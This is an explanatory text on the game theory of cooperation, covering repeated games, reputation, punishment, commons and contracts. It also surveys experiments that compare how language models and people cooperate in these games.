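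Repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, leads back to round one.

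Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible without making it safe. At *δ* = 3/4 the players expect four rounds, and a choice between grim trigger and constant defection has these total payoffs:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 8, 8 | 3, 6 |
| **A always defects** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is a player's better choice only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, is A's better choice only if A believes there is more than a one-third chance that B will also play it. At *δ* = 1/2, A would have to be certain that B will play it.

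There are many other equilibria besides these two. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone. In the standard game, each player can secure a payoff of 1 per round by defecting. For example, A might cooperate in every round while B defects in every third, which gives A an average of 1.33 and B 2.33. If B threatens to defect forever if A ever retaliates, A does better to tolerate B's occasional defections. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is. Repetition can also sustain cooperation that harms outsiders, as when rival sellers keep their prices high.

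### Tit-for-tat and its weakness

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for two computer tournaments. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), 14 game theorists took part in the first, which had a fixed length, and the second, which had a random end, drew 62 entries. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest programs, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one, so it never defects first, retaliates at once, and cooperates again as soon as the partner does. It cannot outscore its partner in any single match, but it won the tournaments because its matches tended to give both sides high scores.

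A single mistake is enough to spoil this. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

If two players each copy the other's last move, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting, and both average 1.5 points a round instead of 2. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. However rare the mistakes are, the two players cooperate only half the time in the long run.

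The remedy is to forgive some defections. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version of tit-for-tat that cooperates after a defection with some probability *q*. Too much generosity invites exploitation. In a long game with the standard payoffs, a partner who always defects gets 3 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2*q* per round. Mutual cooperation gives 2 per round, so a player can forgive up to half of all defections without making constant defection more rewarding than cooperation.

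People seem to be more forgiving when some choices are changed by mistake. In most versions of an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate that strategies that wait before retaliating, or return to cooperation afterwards, accounted for 47% of play without these errors and 74% with them.

### How people play

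Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Participants played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner for each game. The table shows the estimated share who cooperated in the first round of a game, for payoffs somewhat more favorable to cooperation than the standard ones, with a threshold of one third.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
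|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The chance of another round hardly affects how beginners play, but after fifteen games it makes a difference of 61 percentage points in cooperation. Uncertainty about when the game will end also matters. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó found that people cooperated less in fixed-length control games than in games with a random end and the same expected length.

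Theory predicts the direction of these effects better than the level of cooperation. By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but only 49% did so when it could. The figure was 56% in games where cooperating is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. In the standard game, that requires a two-thirds chance of another round. In one small experiment with payoffs equivalent to the standard ones and a 75% chance of another round, an estimated 40% of participants played tit-for-tat, 21% played grim trigger and 30% always defected. The rest played a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

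Most of this cooperation looks strategic. When Dreber and colleagues asked participants about their motives, most said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, people could choose differently depending on whether a round was the last, and very few returned a partner's cooperation in the last round.

### Language models as partners

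*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three early language models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, play 100 rounds against opponents that defected randomly at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people usually are, and seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds.

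That finding is now out of date. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 already tended not to forgive even one defection. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best strategies, with a mixture of retaliation and generosity, and adapted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy.

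Differences between models have since become very large. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in prisoner's dilemmas and related games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length in advance. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
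|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

People in such games typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Claude cooperated far more often than that, and Gemini less often. The overall rates for the nine frontier models and the 16 smaller ones are not fully comparable, because the frontier models faced only scripted opponents, while the smaller ones also played each other. Models' responses to a partner's previous move are more informative. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did, so its partner could not influence it even over repeated rounds.

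Affonso considers Claude Opus 4.6 more forgiving than Gemini 3 Pro, and believes that its forgiveness prevents a permanent feud after one defection. But it forgives only 4.5% of defections. If two such agents started taking turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players can, they would continue until one of them let a defection pass. That would take about 22 rounds on average, and the games lasted only ten.

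GPT-5.2 has also played people directly. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, recruited 234 participants for seven games each, with an 80% chance of another round after every round. Most knowingly played GPT-5.2, and 54 played one another. Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least 98% of games, while people did so in 50 to 65%. It then mostly played tit-for-tat. When cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first, but GPT-5.2 retaliated for longer than people did.

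A conversation before the game raised the rate at which people cooperated with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. When players could chat before every round, both cooperated in 83% of rounds if one was GPT-5.2 and in 69% if both were human. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and only 40 with each other, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does show that people can sustain cooperation with an AI partner at least as well as with a human one.

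### Neighbours in a network

In a network, each player has several partners at once. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* took its human data from an earlier experiment by Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in which 625 people each had four neighbours on a grid and another 604 had between 2 and 16. Each round, players chose a single action towards all their neighbours, so retaliating against a defector also hurt any cooperators among them. In a control version, the neighbours changed every round.

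*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* ran nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on the grid. The models behaved very differently from one another, and the researchers continued with llama4:16x17b because its average was closest to the human average. The table compares its cooperation rates with people's.

| Network | People, fixed neighbours | Model, fixed neighbours | People, changing neighbours | Model, changing neighbours |
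|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% | 36.1% |

The group averages therefore match only approximately, and partly because the best of nine candidates was chosen. Individual agents also varied less than people did. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents.

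The agents and people also followed different decision rules. As more of their neighbours cooperated, people's willingness to cooperate changed roughly linearly, along one line if they had just cooperated and another if they had just defected. The agents often reacted more strongly, and on the grid, those that had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought the fluctuations in group cooperation closer to the human pattern on fixed networks, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

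### Long memories

Reciprocity needs memory, so an agent with a longer record of its partner's behaviour might be expected to cooperate more. *The Memory Curse* tested this with seven models in four games. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer memory eroded cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The prisoner's dilemma was the mildest case:

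| Model | No memory | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

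Only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B deteriorated in this game, but other models did in other games. Gemma-3-12B, for example, fell from 51.2% to 9.5% in a game about trusting a partner.

The researchers attribute the decline to the content of the record rather than its length. A single defection stays visible for up to 80 rounds, along with every retaliation that follows. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation, actual cooperation recovered substantially. Writing out its reasoning could also make an agent less forgiving. In the game where this mattered most for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. Generous tit-for-tat solves a similar problem by forgiving some defections, and an agent with a short memory forgives automatically because old defections drop out of view. Ma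 and colleagues found in 2021 that limited memory helped people cooperate too.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rate rose to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and to nearly that in the other three games. They take this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate, which would protect it poorly against a partner who defects.

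### Resets, upgrades and new partners

After a complete reset, which left the models with no memory (the table's first column), every model cooperated less than it did with two rounds of memory, even though another round was just as likely. The threat of retaliation deters defection only if the partner will remember the offence. If two agents meet again with probability 0.9 but the record of their dealings survives only half the time, the figure to compare with the threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is below the threshold for the standard game, so an agent does better by defecting, even though the two will very likely meet again.

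GPT-5.2 was in a similar position in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, because the experimenters reset it before each of the seven games. It gave every participant a fresh start, including those who had exploited it in the previous game. Human participants also got a new partner for each game, but they kept their experience from earlier games.

Reciprocity can survive a reset if the principals stay the same. A firm whose agents each run for an hour may deal with the same supplier for years, and it can give each new agent the record of past dealings. Reciprocity then depends more on that record and the firm's interest in the relationship than on how long any one agent runs.

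Upgrades cause a different problem, because an agent's record survives but no longer predicts its behaviour. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Google's models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A supplier who had learned to trust a customer's agent could find that it behaves very differently the day after an upgrade, whereas people seldom change that quickly.

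In a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small models a similar task. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. When partners changed, Gemma 7B's cooperation dropped only from 93% to 88%, and Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%. This was a school project in which the changing partners had no memory, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, also found that GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed neighbours, the reverse of the human pattern. With changing neighbours, llama4:16x17b cooperated less on the grid but more on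 the uneven network. None of these models is recent, and both Gao and Raffo and Han and colleagues told theirs to act as a human would, which may have affected the results.

### Imitation or calculation

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about tit-for-tat, so an agent could follow the strategy without working out whether it is beneficial. One way to tell imitation from reasoning is to change something that should affect the decision. By this test, early models mostly imitated. Anwar and Georgalos cite experiments in which neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 responded much to the chance of another round, which in theory matters most. Their own study doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 responds to it, because they kept the chance at 80% throughout.

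Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour looks more like calculation. It cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, which is close to the most profitable strategy against a tit-for-tat player. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up the extra gain from defecting in the last round more than half the time. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that Claude may just not have applied backward induction.

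Researchers can also test agents by changing something that should make no difference. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round games in English and Vietnamese, and multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10. Cooperation varied with both the language and the scale of the payoffs, although neither affects which choice is best. The language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

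Llama 3.3 70B is harder to classify. In the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, it almost always cooperated once it could see its partner's past moves. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its partner defected. A calculating player might well cooperate in a game that will probably continue and defect in one that ends after ten rounds, but it would have no reason to cooperate more often after a defection, as Llama did in Affonso's games.

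In their first game, people hardly respond to the chance of another round, but they learn to do so by playing. An AI agent that starts every game with no memory of earlier ones remains a beginner in this respect, unless it gained that experience in training.

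## Reputation, punishment and the upkeep of shared resources

### Reputation

Unlike direct reciprocity, reputation can give people a reason to help a stranger they will never meet again, because their next partner may have heard what they did. Biologists call cooperation "indirect reciprocity" when it lasts because third parties learn how someone has behaved and treat that person accordingly. Gossip, credit histories and online reviews all spread this kind of information.

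Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out the condition for it in 1998. Suppose everyone meets many partners in turn, never the same one twice, and each partner knows a person's record with probability *q*. People give unless they know that their partner is a defector. Someone who follows this rule pays *c* and receives *b* at each meeting. Someone who always keeps pays nothing, but receives *b* only from partners who don't know the record, an average of *b*(1 − *q*). Giving is better when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

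*qb* > *c*

Reputation can sustain giving under a version of Hamilton's rule in which relatedness is replaced by the chance that a partner knows the giver's record. If the giver gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 2, partners must know the record more than half the time. If the recipient gains 20, more than one time in twenty is enough.

Observers who know only who gave and who kept can misjudge people. Suppose Ann keeps her gift for no good reason, and Ben, who has heard about it, refuses to give to Ann. Carla hears only that Ben refused somebody, so she refuses Ben, and Dev then refuses Carla. Four people now have bad reputations because of one selfish act, though three of them followed the rule. Carla would have given to Ben if she had known whom he had refused. To judge a defection, an observer therefore has to know whom it was against and what that person had done before.

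Game theorists disagree about how much of a person's history a reputation system should include. According to Tewolde and colleagues, simple rules that consider only a person's own actions seem to fit human behaviour better. A fuller record also identifies people who give to everyone, including defectors, and so leave it to others to refuse the defectors.

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested language models in a giving game where donors could see how the recipient had treated earlier partners. Each new generation of agents learned from the most successful strategies of the previous one. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated far more than groups of GPT-4o, so the same records helped some models much more than others.

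### Public goods and the cost of punishing

Refusing to help a defector works between two people but not in a larger group. In the three-player public goods game, each unit a player contributes returns half a unit to every player. The table shows what one player ends up with.

| Others who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

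In every row, a player earns half a unit more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. If one player free rides and another retaliates by not contributing in the next round, the third player also loses half a unit, despite having done nothing wrong.

Costly punishment avoids this by reducing only the free rider's payoff. Suppose a player can pay to reduce another player's payoff by three times the amount spent. A penalty of half a unit cancels the gain from free riding and costs the punisher one sixth of a unit. But the punisher ends with 0.83, while the other contributor, who did not punish, still has 1. Each contributor would therefore prefer the other to punish, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. A player who cares only about money and will never meet the others again should not punish anyone, so the possibility of punishment won't deter free riders who expect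 this.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that people will pay to punish free riders they will not meet again. In their 2002 experiment, each member of a four-person group received 20 units per round, and each unit contributed to a shared pool returned 0.4 to every member. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. In some rounds participants could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member, and 84% did so at least once. In the last round without punishment, 59% of participants contributed nothing, while in the last round with punishment, 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. Participants said that free riders made them angry, which may explain why they paid to punish them.

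Each unit spent on punishment lowers the group's total earnings by four. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found that punishment made groups better off over 50 rounds but not over 10. Once free riders expect to be punished, the threat is usually enough to make them contribute, so nobody has to spend anything on punishing them.

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same game in 16 cities in 2008. In Boston, participants punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had, but in Athens and Muscat they punished generous contributors about as much as free riders. Some of this looked like revenge by people who had been punished earlier. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Punishing cooperators was more common in societies with weak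 rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging.

### Lasting commons

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow and bears only part of the damage. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a game of this kind. Each of four players takes up to 30 tokens, and every token is worth 2.3 minus 0.025 for each token the group takes. The group does best if each player takes about 11.5, which earns them 13.2 apiece. If one player takes 29 instead, that player earns 20.7 and the others earn 8.2 each. In equilibrium, everyone takes 18.4 and earns 8.5.

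The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that many communities had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared successes with failures and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
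- Most people who are subject to the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones nested within them.

The Swiss village of Törbel met most of these conditions. A rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it tied each villager's use of the pasture to their own supply of winter feed. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so he gained by enforcing the rule. This solved the second-order free-rider problem without relying on anyone to punish out of anger.

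Ostrom also distinguished between taking from a resource and maintaining it. A village may limit how much fish it catches but neglect its irrigation canals, or the reverse. Experiments with AI agents therefore have to cover both commons, where agents must limit what they take, and public goods, where they must contribute to upkeep.

### Agents that prefer rewards

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents a choice that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had given to people in 2006. In each of 15 rounds, agents joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment removed 3. The table compares some of the models with the human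 participants from 2006.

| | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than Llama and GPT-4o and were less likely to join the group with sanctions. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting come from single runs.

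Llama contributed as much as the humans did but hardly ever punished. Rewards in this game only move tokens from one member to another, and they have to continue for as long as members expect them, whereas a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens once everyone contributes. Llama's groups had no free riders to deter, so the experiment doesn't show whether its rewards would have sustained contributions in a group that included some.

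*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) applied the rules of the 16-city study to models from the Qwen 2.5 family. When people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, could not punish, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size tested, so they did not show the decline that punishment prevents among people. Letting the models punish had no effect on cooperation, and they directed the punishment at contributors.

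### People and agents in the same commons

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishing lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore take 10 tonnes each a month indefinitely. Most models of the time took too much, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could not talk overused it by 22% compared with those that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level.

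A later experiment, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents picking apples in the same virtual orchard. Its six trees held up to 64 apples. Apples grew back more slowly when fewer remained on a tree, and a tree disappeared permanently when someone took its last apple. The people were told to collect as many apples as they could. A separate AI player, trained by reinforcement learning, also picked greedily throughout, and further apples disappeared at random.

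The human and agent groups both went through nine rounds of increasing difficulty. Each round had one to three losses, and in each loss every apple at risk had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing. After each round, the agents answered 20 questions about their experience and carried the lessons forward. In the groups that could communicate, people sent voice messages of up to 10 seconds and agents sent texts of up to 50 words.

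The researchers combined four measures into one score: how many apples remained, how many trees survived, how equally players shared the harvest, and how long players went between apples. They compared each measure with the same baseline for every group. The score uses a harmonic mean, so a group cannot make up for dead trees by sharing equally.

| | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
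| **People** | High scores that stayed stable as losses increased | Slightly higher scores |
| **GPT-4 agents** | Scores fell sharply as losses increased | Higher scores, but still a sharp fall in the hardest rounds |

People and agents picked apples at similar rates and shared them about equally. The main difference was that people usually left the last apple on a tree, while the agents tended to take it. The agents' orchards were bare in under 250 time steps, so only people played a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. About 60% of their trees survived.

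Communication had a surprisingly small effect on people here, given that reviews cited by Anwar and Georgalos rank it among the strongest aids to human cooperation. People were already sparing the trees without talking, so they may have had little left to gain. Where communication did help, people may have used it to keep the greedy player away from the apples, which would also explain why the harvest became slightly less equal. Both groups mostly exchanged information about the orchard and spent little time making agreements. People asked more questions, while agents more often announced their own plans.

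The comparison was not entirely even, because people saw the orchard on a screen, whereas GPT-4 received a written summary of a map made of text characters. GPT-4 may therefore sometimes have failed to notice that an apple was the last on its tree. It is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write strategies and turn them into code, which kept costs down because the code could play without further calls to the model. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that was "altruistic", "prosocial" or similar, and half for one that was "selfish" or similar. This produced 9,216 strategies for a public goods game, a commons game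 and a game about preventing a disaster.

They then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user whose agent had earned more. The table shows the groups' eventual total payoff, scaled from 0% for the worst possible to 100% for the best.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 57% | 23% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% |

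Selfish strategies took over in all three games when the groups were large. In groups of four, chance sometimes puts several cooperative agents together, and their success encourages other users to copy them. This group selection weakens in groups of 64 because random groups of that size have similar shares of cooperative agents.

The public goods game also became harder as groups grew. The pot always doubled, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Strategies could see how many others had cooperated but not who they were, so they could not track reputations or punish individuals. The results therefore apply to anonymous agents whose users copy successful strategies, and Willis and colleagues recommend reputation systems and communication channels to prevent such outcomes.

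Similarly, programs that collect training data for language models have already sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

### Contributing to avoid a shared loss

In the six-player collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%.

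When Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, half of their human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached it in every game, even when there was no risk. Grok 4.20 did too, but it contributed so much that its players kept only about 5 units each. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always narrowly missed the target.

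Because of this, groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped better with Qwen because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary. Contributing an exact fair share is efficient when everyone is reliable, but it leaves no margin if one player drops out.

The player who contributes least in a game keeps the most, so imitation of higher earners favoured Qwen in a simulated population of six agents. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, agents also compared themselves with members of more successful groups, so imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

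### Reasoning or the prompt?

Reasoning models contributed little in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which raises the question of whether reasoning itself leads to free riding. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared related models with and without reasoning in a single-round public goods game. Four players each had 100 points, and contributions were doubled and then split equally among all four. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

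| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Extended thinking: 93% |

Most of these pairs consist of separately trained models, so reasoning may not be the only difference. But GPT-4o's contribution rate also fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. When Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o with o1 over ten rounds, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google also punished less, although results for the other two developers were mixed.

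Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the models what to aim for, so the models had to infer whether to earn as much as possible, help the group or behave as a considerate person would. In one trial, the last reasoning step GPT-4o listed was to ensure its self-interest.

Stating a goal can change behaviour just as much. In the collective-risk game with no risk, adding one sentence to say that only the player's own cash mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. But it did not make them respond properly to risk. At a risk of 10%, both still contributed about 20 units, even though contributing lowered a player's expected payoff.

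Even details unrelated to the goal can affect what models choose. Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off reasoning where they could and filled in a suggested choice for the model. The same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and largely ignore it under another. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), models contributed more when the game was called "Teamwork" than when it was called "Taxation". Letting players see one another's contributions raised the models' average from about 35% to 60% of their money, compared with a rise of 6% among people. Huynh and colleagues found that contributions usually started higher and fell more gradually when the instructions were in English than in Vietnamese.

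Wording alone does not explain these results, because Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story and changed its payoffs. Yet reasoning made little difference to several later models. In Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time in one condition and about 40% in the other. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it reasoned. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told Gemini models how similar their partner was and found much the same cooperation at every level of reasoning effort. Describing the partner as a certain percentage "different" instead of the equivalent percentage "similar" reduced cooperation.

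Reasoning therefore caused free riding in some models from 2024 and early 2025, but it doesn't in general. A plausible explanation is that a model that answers at once falls back on the helpful habits it learned in training, while one that reasons works out which action best serves the goal it infers. If it infers that the goal is to maximize its own payoff, free riding is the correct choice in a single-round game. What a model reasons about also matters. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, agents managed the resource better after considering what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

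### What reputation would need among agents

In several of these experiments, agents could not build reputations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers in every round, and Willis and colleagues showed them only totals. Free riding under these conditions is not evidence that agents would ignore their reputations if they had them.

Reputation works only if an agent keeps the same identity over time. People cannot easily change their face or name, but an operator can start a new agent under a new name within seconds. If an agent gains more by cheating than it loses by changing its name, a bad record won't deter it. Online marketplaces have long had this problem with sellers who open new accounts. The marketplaces can require a deposit or make newcomers earn trust through small transactions, but this also burdens honest newcomers. Tying every agent to a registered person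 or company would make it harder to escape a bad record.

The identity must also have a clear referent. A record of one short-lived instance contains too little to be useful, while a record of a model mixes the conduct of thousands of agents with different instructions. A record of the principal covers the party that chose those instructions, but it should also note the model version, since Affonso found large changes in cooperation from one version to the next.

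The record must reach future partners often enough to satisfy *qb* > *c*, and it must show whom an agent defected against. Software can store and search such histories far more easily than people can spread them through gossip. But partners must also be able to trust the reports, and an operator with a thousand agents could have them all praise one another.

Finally, the agent or its principal must have something to lose. If the agent is short-lived, the penalty has to fall on its principal, who could lose customers, a deposit or access to a service. Where reputation is too weak, agents may need binding contracts or mediators, which were the most effective mechanisms Tewolde and colleagues tested.

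A shared online service could meet several of Ostrom's conditions fairly easily. Registered accounts would establish who may use it, and logs would record how much each account uses. The operator could slow an account that exceeds its share and suspend it only if the overuse continued. Since the operator loses customers when the service is overloaded, it has a reason to enforce these limits, much as Törbel's official did. Users would find it harder to get a say in the rules, because the operator can usually set them alone.

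## Contracts, mediators and readable programs

Repetition and reputation reward cooperation later, and only if a partner remembers it or hears about it. A binding agreement can make cooperation worthwhile immediately, even between strangers who will never meet again. It works through commitment, which means binding one's own later choices in a way that others can see.

### A contract in the prisoner's dilemma

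Suppose A and B sign a contract before they play the standard game. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator an amount *t*.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if *t* is more than 1. Both players then cooperate, so nobody has to pay. If *t* is 0.5, defecting is still better by half a unit whatever B does.

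The same idea works in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game, a player gains half a unit by keeping their unit instead of contributing it. If everyone who keeps their unit must pay *t* to each contributor, contributing improves a player's net payments by 2*t*, so any *t* above a quarter makes contributing the better choice.

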